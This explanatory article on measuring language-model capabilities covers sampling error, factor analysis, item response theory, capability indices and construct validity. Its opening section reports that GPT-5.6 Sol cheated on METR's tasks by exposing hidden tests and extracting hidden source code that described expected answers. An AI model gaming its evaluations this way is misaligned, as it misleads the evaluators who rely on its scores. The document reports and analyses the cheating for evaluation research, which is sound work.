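GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

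| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which measures how often the model completed tasks within the rules. This may underestimate what the model could do, because it might have been able to solve honestly the tasks it cheated on. If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model satisfied the grader by any means. That could interest someone worried about models exploiting software, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can do the engineering work that the tasks represent.

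Discarding the attempts seems closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, which ignores outputs that are not attempts at the task. But it left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. This shortage of data on long tasks is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than a year.

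METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from the general trend and other results from OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Reporting only the time horizon of 11.3 hours leaves all of this out.

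### Sampling error

Most benchmarks are samples, so a different set of items would have given a somewhat different score, even with sound items and marking. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard method for calculating this uncertainty. The benchmark of all 10,000 two-digit sums has no sampling error as a test of those sums, because it includes every one.

Suppose a model gets 200 of 250 independent items right, a score of 80%. The standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the score as a proportion and *n* is the number of items:

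√(0.8 × 0.2 / 250) = 0.0253

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 0.0496, so the 95% interval is 80% plus or minus about 5 percentage points, or 75% to 85%. If researchers repeatedly drew 250 items and calculated the interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate. Halving the width takes four times as many items. The interval does not account for errors caused by wrong answer keys or contamination, and adding items does not reduce them.

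The calculation treats the items as independent. If the 250 items were five questions on each of 50 passages, and the model always got all five right or all five wrong, there would be only 50 independent results, and the interval would widen to plus or minus 11 points. Miller found that allowing for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test.

When two models answer the same items, comparing their results item by item is more precise than comparing only their scores. Suppose a second model gets 210 of the 250 right, or 84%. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a difference of 4 points, plus or minus 6.7, which could easily be chance. But suppose the models disagree on only 18 items, with the second model right on 14 and the first on 4. Miller's paired method, which uses the difference on each item, then gives 4 points, plus or minus 3.3, so the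 second model is probably better, though perhaps only slightly.

When a model makes no mistakes (*p* = 1), the standard formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow on small benchmarks, and recommends other methods for those with fewer than a few hundred items.

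A perfect score on 200 random items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5% at the usual 95% level. If a model errs on a proportion *e* of all possible items, its chance of getting all 200 right is (1 − *e*)²⁰⁰. That chance is about 13% when *e* is 1%, and falls to 5% when *e* is about 1.5%. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which estimates the upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, allows for error in both directions and puts the limit slightly higher, at 1.9%.

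A model with an error rate of 1.5% would make about 150 mistakes in 10,000 answers. An evaluator would need about 3,000 items answered without a mistake to support a claim that a model errs less than once in 1,000. The items would also have to be drawn at random from the tasks the model will face, because a perfect score on easy items doesn't show that its error rate on hard ones is low.

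## Finding the dimensions along which models differ

Even a carefully checked score describes only one benchmark. People who compare models usually want to make broader claims, such as that one model is better at reasoning than another. To do that, they need a dimension, which is a scale for comparing all models across many tasks. Researchers have inferred dimensions from correlations between scores, built them by rating what each task demands, and borrowed them from theories of human cognition. They disagree on how many dimensions there are.

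### Inferring factors from correlations

If models that do well at arithmetic also tend to do well at algebra, a single ability may lie behind both scores. Factor analysis, which psychologists have used on human test scores for over a century, makes this idea precise. It looks for a few latent factors, which are unobserved variables that would account for the way scores on several tests vary together. Here are invented scores for four models, in per cent:

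| Model | Arithmetic | Algebra | Summaries | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 78 | 81 | 79 |
| B | 79 | 81 | 38 | 42 |
| C | 41 | 39 | 82 | 78 |
| D | 38 | 42 | 39 | 41 |

The average on every test is 60. Across the four models, the two mathematics tests have a correlation of about 0.99, and so do the two reading tests. But the correlation between a mathematics test and a reading test is always between −0.10 and 0.10. Two factors are therefore enough to describe the table, and "mathematics" and "reading" are obvious names for them.

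The factor model breaks down the scores of each AI model as follows:

x = Lf + e

- *x* is the list of the model's scores, measured here in points above or below the average. For model B it is 19, 21, −22 and −18.
- *f* is the list of factor scores, which give the model's position on each factor. Model B has +1 for mathematics and −1 for reading.
- *L* is the table of loadings, which say how far each test score moves with one unit of each factor. One unit of mathematics adds about 20 points to arithmetic and algebra and nothing to the other two tests. One unit of reading adds about 20 points to summaries and comprehension.
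- *e* is whatever the factors leave over, including chance and anything peculiar to one test.

For model B, *Lf* is 20, 20, −20 and −20, so *e* is −1, 1, −2 and 2.

An analyst has only the scores and must estimate everything else. She usually starts by rescaling the scores so that every test has the same spread. If the factors are uncorrelated, each loading is then the correlation between a test and a factor. Two tests that load 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor, and on no other, should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The software searches for loadings whose implied correlations are as close as possible to the observed ones. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains. For the test that loads 0.8, that share is 64%, and the other 36% is unique to the test.

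Several sets of factors can fit the same scores equally well. The analyst could describe the four models by their overall level and their lean towards mathematics, instead of by mathematics and reading. Model B would then have an overall level of 0 and a lean of +1, and the predicted scores would be the same. Statisticians call a switch between such descriptions a rotation. The analyst can't tell from the scores whether these models have two separate abilities or a general ability and a lean, and has to choose on other grounds.

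### Item response theory

A test score hides which items a model got right. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses the individual answers. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where exp(*z*) means the constant 2.718 raised to the power *z*. The model's ability is *θ*, and the other quantities describe the item. Its difficulty is *b*, and its discrimination, *a*, says how sharply the item separates models just below that difficulty from models just above it. The guessing parameter, *c*, is the success rate of a model with very little ability, which would be about 0.25 for a question with four options.

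If an item has guessing 0.25, discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, a model with ability 1 has a success rate of 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 80%. A model with ability 0 would succeed 62.5% of the time, and one with ability −3 about 29%, which is hardly better than guessing. Raising the discrimination to 3 would increase the success rate at ability 1 to 96% but leave the rate at ability 0 unchanged.

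An analyst estimates the abilities and item parameters together from a large table of right and wrong answers. The scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the difference *θ* − *b* matters. An ability of 1 can therefore be interpreted only after the analyst defines 0, often as the average ability of the models in the sample.

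### How many factors researchers have found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, made an early attempt to find such factors in language models. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance. The factors were correlated, most strongly comprehension and reasoning, at 0.51.

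The 29 models, which included GPT-3 and its relatives, are now of historical interest and were a small sample for this kind of analysis. The researchers acknowledged that the measures of fit were poor, although a second statistical method also gave three factors. The reasoning factor looks particularly fragile. Two versions of the same OpenAI model score 3.58 and 3.11 on it, the next highest score is 1.04, and 23 of the 29 models score below zero. Much of what the analysis called reasoning may have been whatever distinguished those two versions from the other models.

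Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a far larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. They found a general factor, on which all the tests depended to some degree, and a narrower one that combined knowledge with reading and writing. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, needed only one factor, which explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 well-known benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

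In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) derived eight factors from the performance of 60 models on 44 tasks, including general language understanding, comprehension of long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The factors explain most of the variance in every task. The largest unexplained share is 38%, for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects.

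These four studies used software to find the factors. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, instead specified six possible structures in advance and tested each against the answers of more than 4,000 models to items from six benchmarks. One structure had six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark, and another had a single general ability. The researchers preferred a structure in which every item depends on both a general factor and a separate factor for its own benchmark.

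The researchers measured how far the correlations implied by each structure departed from the real ones, so lower values are better. Six unrelated abilities gave 0.09, a single ability 0.06, and the preferred structure 0.05. A more flexible version, which let the benchmark factors correlate with one another, gave 0.04 but was much worse at predicting held-back answers. They judged predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, which was 0.95 for the preferred structure and 0.77 for the flexible one. Six unrelated abilities also reached 0.95, so the case for a general factor here depends on the correlations between benchmarks, not on better predictions.

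Even the preferred structure left some correlations unexplained. Some structures also still fit well after the researchers randomly shuffled items between benchmarks, which suggests that a benchmark's name doesn't fully describe what its items have in common.

The choice of structure can affect which model looks best. Hardy and colleagues used a form of item response theory to estimate each model's general factor, adjusting for factors such as who had submitted the model. Only one of the models in the top 1% of the original leaderboard was also in the top 1% on this measure, although about 90% of them were in its top 10%. An evaluator could rely on such a leaderboard to find a group of strong models, but not to identify the strongest.

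### Why the number of factors varies

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | A general factor and a narrower one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | A general factor and one for each benchmark |

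These results conflict less than they seem to, because the number of factors depends on the models, the tests and the method.

The invented table shows that the number of factors depends on which models are included. Mathematics and reading scores follow different patterns only because models B and C are specialists. If an analyst replaced those two with models that were equally good or bad at everything, all four tests would rise and fall together and one factor would be enough, even though the tests and models A and D were unchanged. Real samples are not random either. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on their leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, which makes the sample less varied than its size suggests. A sample that runs from very small models to very large ones can also produce a strong general factor, and Kearns argues that such factors are often proxies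 for model size.

The choice of tests matters in the same way, since an analysis can't find a factor that none of its tests depends on. Burnell and colleagues included several direct tests of next-word prediction and found a language-modelling factor. The 10 benchmarks that gave a single factor were all chosen as standard measures of intelligence or practical ability. The same team found that a test of visual puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of standard benchmarks. They had results for only a few models, so this is weak evidence that a wider range of tests might give more than one factor.

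The factors found also depend on the analyst's decisions. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than a factor extracted from random data. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that explained more variance than a single test would, and aimed to cover 85% of the variance, which usually keeps more factors. They also required their factors to be uncorrelated, which tends to spread any general ability across several factors, much as the invented models can be described by two abilities or by a general level and a lean.

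To check whether their result was stable, Maimon and colleagues left out a random 30% of the models. All eight factors reappeared with little change, and leaving out any one task made even less difference. This is good evidence that the factors do not depend on a few unusual models or tasks, but it doesn't show that they would hold for a new generation of models, because the remaining 42 models came from the same group as the ones left out.

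Factor names need similar caution, because the software returns only loadings and someone has to decide what the tests with high loadings have in common. In the work of Burnell and colleagues, one of the tests most closely tied to "reasoning" was BBQ, which tests for social bias. Maimon and colleagues had language models propose the names. The factor named for social and ethical judgement has no loading above 0.38, and one of its two strongest positive loadings is for MMLU, which is mostly a test of academic knowledge. An evaluator should check the loadings before repeating a claim that a model is strong in social and ethical judgement.

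### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, starts from the assumption that one dimension is enough for its purpose. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model. The formula is a relative of the one for items, except that a whole benchmark takes the place of an item and there is no guessing term:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

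Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from the available scores.

The index can compare models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they did take. Suppose *a* is 1 for two benchmarks, an easy one and a hard one. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 2 units above the old model. It scores only 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be another 2 units higher. If the latest model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it is 4 units above the old model, although the two have no benchmark in common.

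The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. The index has no maximum and is meant to track overall progress over many years. No single benchmark can do this, because the best models eventually get nearly everything right.

The chain from old models to new ones is valid only if the benchmarks depend on the same ability. If the hard benchmark mainly tested programming and the easy one mainly tested reading, the 4 units would be a mixture of the two. The index is also a poor guide to choosing a model for a particular job. In the invented table, models B and C both average 60%, so if the four tests were equally difficult and equally steep, they would get the same index even though one does well at mathematics and the other at reading.

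### Rating what each task demands

All the methods so far place a model by comparing it with other models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, consider this a serious weakness, because adding new models can change the factors and every model's position on them. They start with the tasks instead. *Nature* published a later version of the study in April 2026.

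They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which describes levels of one demand from 0 (none) to 5 and above, with examples. Eleven concern cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five concern areas of knowledge, and two concern how unusual a task is and how long it takes. A separate scale measures how hard it is to guess the answer. For example, the Sally–Anne test, which asks where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

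The scale for length accounts for a common way of making tests harder, which is to make each item longer. Models will fail an item more often if it consists of ten simple sums and counts as correct only when all ten are right, but the item requires no more quantitative reasoning than a single sum.

The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rates every item on every scale. Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.
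2. The model under study attempts all the items.
3. For each scale, the researchers look at how its success rate falls as the demand rises. At each level they use only items on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure is more likely to be due to the demand in question.
4. They fit a curve to these success rates. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time.

Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, based on about 3,800 items, of which it answered 62% correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items to the test would lower the model's accuracy to below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level of difficulty would not have changed. The model's ability would also stay the same if a hundred new models took the test.

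The same ratings show what a benchmark requires. A set of Chinese civil service examination questions that is supposed to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on nearly every other scale, so a model could fail it for many reasons. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of demands that they can't separate models of different ability.

To test whether the ratings have predictive value, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict, from an item's ratings alone, whether a particular model would get it right. They judged the predictions by the measure described above, on which guessing gives 0.5. The average over 15 models was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A Llama model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on new ones, at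 0.79. It took about 300 hours to train for each model under study, while the program that used ratings took four seconds once the items had been rated. *Scales++ (2025)* uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test items.

These are good results for predicting success on a single question. But six of the scales predicted success almost as well as all 18, and some scales rise and fall together across the items, so the results do not show that models have 18 separate abilities. The 15 models are also old, and the best of them, OpenAI's o1, already had some abilities above 5, where there were few items to test it. Harder items could extend the scales without changing the earlier results.

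The main weakness is that a rating describes what a task appears to demand, and a model may do the task another way. A rater would say that 47 + 36 requires a little quantitative reasoning. The stored table of 10,000 sums returns 83 without any reasoning, yet the procedure would credit it with that ability. The scale for unusual tasks is partly meant to address this, because a model is less likely to have memorised an unusual item. But the scale measures how familiar an item is likely to be in general, not whether a particular model has seen it or how that model handles it. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of five people (average correlation 0.86), which shows that GPT-4o and people understand the rubrics in much the same way, but is not evidence about how the models under study solve the tasks.

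### Borrowing dimensions from human psychology

Researchers could use psychologists' detailed classification of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes the components of general intelligence from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. This theory, derived from factor analyses of human test scores, arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) above many narrower ones.

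Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory to define ten areas of ability: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. They divide each area into narrower abilities, choose tests for them, and weight the ten areas equally in the total score. GPT-4 reached 27% of the level of a well-educated adult, and GPT-5 reached just under 60%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

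That zero is a good argument for the approach. A factor analysis of popular benchmarks could not have found it, partly because the benchmarks don't test for the missing ability, and partly because an ability that every model lacks can't explain differences between them. A list of abilities made in advance shows what is missing, and can make it easier to notice when something else is substituting for an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn, for example, that a model that accepts very long prompts can seem to remember even though it has stored nothing.

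The total score is harder to interpret than the profile of scores across the ten areas. The equal weights were chosen rather than derived from evidence, and under them a system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would score 90%. If the tenth area were memory storage, the system would forget everything it learned on a job, which could rule it out for much of the work people do.

A more basic difficulty is that the theory describes how people differ, and AI models may not differ in the same ways. A test that measures an ability in people may also not measure the same ability in a model. Zhou and colleagues also drew on human psychology when they chose their scales, but they left out working memory and processing speed because they consider these uninformative about AI systems. This is reasonable for their purpose, since they want to predict a model's successes and need only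 the scales that help with that. Hendrycks and colleagues include both abilities, which is also reasonable because they compare models with an educated adult and should cover what adults can do.

An experiment by Haznitrama and colleagues shows how a test designed for people can measure something different in AI models. They adapted a test of spatial working memory, in which a player opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The models had no memory between turns, so the researchers included the full record of earlier moves in every prompt. Eleven people averaged 0.90 without such a record and 0.98 with it, so their main difficulty was remembering. Several models scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures, even with the record. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description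 that contained no information beyond what was in the picture. The lower score therefore mostly reflected GPT-5's trouble with pictures, not its working memory.

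## Deciding whether a dimension is a real ability

A name such as "working memory" or "reasoning" is a hypothesis about what a set of scores has in common. Before treating a dimension as an ability, an evaluator needs evidence that the scores correlate where the name implies they should. She also has to rule out other explanations for the correlations, such as model size or question format, and check that the tests measure the same thing in all the systems she compares.

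### Convergent and discriminant validity

A test has convergent validity when its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability. MATH and FrontierMath are both benchmarks of difficult mathematics, so models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. A test has discriminant validity when its scores correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. Kearns explains why both are necessary. If MATH scores were no more closely correlated with FrontierMath scores than with scores on a geography quiz, we could conclude that some models are better at benchmarks than others, but we would have no reason to believe in a separate mathematical ability.

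The invented scores in the previous section meet both requirements, because scores on the two mathematics tests correlate strongly with each other and hardly at all with scores on the reading tests. Without the specialist models B and C, the invented scores would not meet the second requirement.

Real benchmarks usually meet the first requirement easily, but the second is harder to meet. The average correlation between tests was 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' study and 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's. A new reasoning benchmark that correlates at 0.7 with an older one may therefore correlate at least as strongly with a test of something else.

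Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an imaginary benchmark called IntelliBench. Its makers argue that it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. But if the other benchmarks do not measure intelligence, the agreement is evidence that IntelliBench does not measure it either. Tests can also agree because they share a format, so agreement between a multiple-choice test and one with written answers is better evidence that they measure the same ability than agreement between two multiple-choice tests.

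An evaluator can't know which correlations to expect without a theory of the ability. Freiesleben gives the example of reasoning, which psychologists expect to correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers disagree about how much of this theory a valid test requires.

### Three accounts of construct validity

Freiesleben compares three accounts of what makes a test a valid measure of a construct:

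- On the nomological account, which Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955, a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to observable results. A test is valid if its scores show the relations that the network predicts.
- On the inferential account, which Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, the question is whether evidence and assumptions justify a particular interpretation or use of the scores.
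- On the causal account, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2004, the construct must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores.

Suppose a model scores 90% on a reasoning benchmark. A follower of Cronbach and Meehl would check whether models with high scores also do well at logic, planning and working memory. A follower of Kane would ask what the score will be used for. If someone wants to use the model to fill in tax forms, they need evidence that the score predicts success at that task. A follower of Borsboom would look in the models for a reasoning ability that raises or lowers their scores.

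Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best one for language models. He thinks the causal account requires too much, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and researchers have found mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours. He objects that the inferential account concentrates on how scores are used and does little to clarify what reasoning is. Cronbach and Meehl's network helps clarify this without requiring proof that reasoning exists inside the model. It is also easier to test on models than on people, because researchers can run many more benchmarks on one model than they could give to one person.

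To apply the account, Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Researchers would write tests for the narrow tasks that the theory places under reasoning, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. They would combine the results into a weighted score for reasoning, then check whether its correlations match those the theory predicts.

The objection to the inferential account applies only to arguments that lack a theory of the construct being measured. In the version of the account that Freiesleben and Zezulka defend, researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. If the conclusion is about a construct such as reasoning, one of the conditions is a theory that explains the construct and how it relates to others.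 Cronbach and Meehl's network can serve as that theory. Freiesleben himself accepts that the accounts can complement one another.

The argument-based approach can also detect a problem that correlations miss. ImageNet is a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. If every model loses 12 points, the old and new scores still correlate perfectly, so a check based only on correlations would not reveal that the old scores overstate how often the models are right on new pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about their error rates elsewhere.

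Cronbach and Meehl's account also makes it hard to tell what is at fault when the data conflict with the network. If models with high reasoning scores have poor working memory, the tests may be bad or the theory may be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. But researchers who always blamed the benchmark could never discover that a theory of human abilities doesn't fit language models. There is already some evidence that it may not. Kearns notes that Ilić and Gignac could not get an acceptable fit when they tried to sort their tests into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory.

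Even a good fit would not show what causes the scores. Freiesleben argues that if the construct causes them, systematic correlations should follow, so a lack of correlations would count against that explanation. Finding correlations is much weaker evidence for it, because other causes can produce them too.

### Thomson's sampling model

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated because all the tests depend on one general ability, which he called *g*. According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), Godfrey Thomson had realised by 1914 that the data did not require this explanation. He showed that scores can also be correlated because the tests draw on overlapping sets of small, independent skills, which he called bonds.

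Suppose there are *N* skills, and a model's level on each is independent of its levels on the others. Levels on each skill have a variance of 1 across models, and a test score is the sum of a model's levels on the skills the test uses. Test A uses a random share *p* of the skills, and test B uses a random share *q*.

1. Test A uses *pN* skills. The variances of independent skills add up, so the variance of its scores is *pN*. The variance for test B is *qN*.
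2. Each skill that A uses has a probability *q* of being in B as well, so the tests share about *pqN* skills.
3. Only the shared skills make the two scores vary together. Each adds 1 to the covariance, which is therefore about *pqN*.

The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

If there are 1,000 skills and each test uses 600 of them at random, any two tests share about 360. Their scores then have a correlation of about 360/600 = 0.6, although there is no general ability.

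The result depends on there being many skills. With 1,000 skills, the overlap will usually be between 345 and 375, which keeps the correlation close to 0.6. If there were only ten skills and each test used six, two tests could share from two to six skills, and the correlation could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. Thomson's original model drew a fixed number of skills for each test. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* notes that giving each skill a fixed chance of being included is easier to analyse and gives much the same results when there are many skills.

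Factor analysis can't show that the general ability is missing, because the correlation between the two tests, √(*pq*), equals √*p* times √*q*. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of √*p* and √*q* fit perfectly. A test that uses 64% of the skills has a loading of 0.8, and one that uses 49% has a loading of 0.7. Their correlation is 0.56, the same as in the earlier example with a single factor.

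The factor in this case corresponds to the model's total over all *N* skills, since the correlation between a test and that total is also √*p*. The total is real and may be useful for prediction, but it is a sum of many causes. Thomson called Spearman's factor "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon", according to *A gaggle of g's*, a history of their dispute. *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that the two men's models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different things about how the brain works. McFarland makes a similar case using simulated test scores in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*.

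*A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests* (Willerman and Bailey, 1987) argues that Thomson's model is probably false of people, because some verbal and nonverbal abilities seem to be anatomically or functionally independent, yet tests of them are correlated. If two tests rely on separate parts of the brain, shared skills can't explain why people who do well on one do well on the other.

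That evidence is about brains and doesn't carry over to language models. Overlap could plausibly explain at least some of the correlations between benchmarks, because nearly all benchmarks require a model to understand a question, follow instructions and give an answer in the right form. Researchers could look for this overlap by training or disabling one skill. On Thomson's model, this should affect only the tests that use that skill.

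### Differences between models and within one model

A factor describes how models differ from one another, which need not match how the parts of any one model are organised. Here are invented scores for two models, each tested with two prompts:

| Model and prompt | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, short prompt | 40 | 50 |
| Small model, step-by-step prompt | 50 | 40 |
| Large model, short prompt | 70 | 80 |
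| Large model, step-by-step prompt | 80 | 70 |

The large model scores 30 points higher than the small one on both tasks with either prompt, so the two abilities rise together across models. Within each model, however, the prompt that raises the arithmetic score by 10 points lowers the translation score by 10 points.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the two tasks use the same components. The large model could add with one set of components and translate with another, and training a bigger model for longer could have improved both sets. Factor analysis can also miss a component that two tasks share. If every model had an equally good component for reading questions, that component would cause no differences in scores and would not appear as a factor, even though disabling it would ruin a model's performance on both tasks.

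To study the organisation within a model, researchers have to vary something about it, such as its prompt, training or working components. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed whether a language model should count as an individual or as a population. Most benchmark studies treat each model as one test taker. Others compare the spread of a single model's answers with the spread across many people, or instruct one model to answer as many different characters. A factor found with one of these designs may not apply to the others.

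Studies that compare models also have fewer independent test takers than they appear to, because some models are modified copies of others, as Hardy and colleagues found on their leaderboard. If a base model happens to be good at both law and chemistry, all its descendants may be too. Counting each descendant as new evidence makes the results look more precise than they are and makes the factors reflect the model families with the most members.

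The effect can be large. Suppose 4,400 models fall into 100 families of 44, and scores on each test have a correlation of 0.9 between members of the same family. For estimating a correlation near zero between two tests, the effective number of models is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r²) = 4,400 / (1 + 43 × 0.81) ≈ 123

where *n* is the number of models, *m* is the size of a family and *r* is the correlation within families. The 95% margin of error is then about 0.18, compared with 0.03 for 4,400 independent models. Ilić and Gignac reduced this problem by removing redundant models, which cut their sample from 3,862 to 591.

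### Kearns's test of model size

Model size, measured by the number of weights, may be a common cause of benchmark scores. Larger models do better on most benchmarks, so scores would rise together even if the abilities had nothing else in common. In an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies mostly reflected size, and proposes a method that separates the two.

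Kearns used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested models with publicly available weights. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion weights, and 4,395 of them had complete results. The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models had not outperformed the average human rater. The tasks included counting objects, detecting sarcasm, and keeping track of objects as people swapped them. All the questions were multiple-choice.

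The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that both involve recalling details from a list, and the lowest was 0.11, between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars. Kearns reports that all the correlations were statistically significant because the sample was so large, but that calculation treats related models as independent. A correlation of 0.11 would be well within the margin of error in the example of 100 families.

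Kearns fitted five factors to the scores, with and without two changes to the usual method. One change was a size term, which makes each factor score depend on the logarithm of the number of weights, plus a remainder for whatever size doesn't explain. The other was to transform the scores before the analysis, because performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. Apart from a rescaling for each task, the transformed score is

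log((B − c) / (1 − B))

where *B* is the proportion of right answers and *c* is the proportion expected from guessing. On a task with two options, this makes a rise from 90% to 98% count for 1.79 units and a rise from 60% to 68% count for only 0.81. The same gain of 8 points counts for more near the top, where further improvement is harder.

| Scores | Size term | Largest factors' shares of common variance |
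|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | Not given |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The first row is the ordinary linear analysis, and the last is Kearns's proposed model. Kearns concludes that including size shows the dominant factor is illusory. But the third row has no size term and gives nearly the same split as the fourth, so the transformation must account for almost all of the change. A result for raw scores with a size term would have been a useful further check.

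The more even split also doesn't show that the models lack a general ability. The method allows the factors to be correlated, and two large correlated factors may depend on something more general.

Kearns tested the claim more directly in a preliminary analysis in the thesis. Kearns estimated how performance on each task rises with model size, subtracted that trend from the scores and measured the correlations again. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the share of variance along the largest single dimension fell from about 62% to 49%. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but models that do better than expected for their size on one task still tend to do so on others.

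Size explained only 47% of the variance in the dominant factor. In Ilić and Gignac's study, it explained 25% of the variance in the general factor. Training data may explain some of the rest. Sühr and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may together track the computing power used in training, which depends on the amount of data as well as the number of weights. A small model trained on a lot of text could then do well on all the benchmarks without the size that Kearns's analysis measures.

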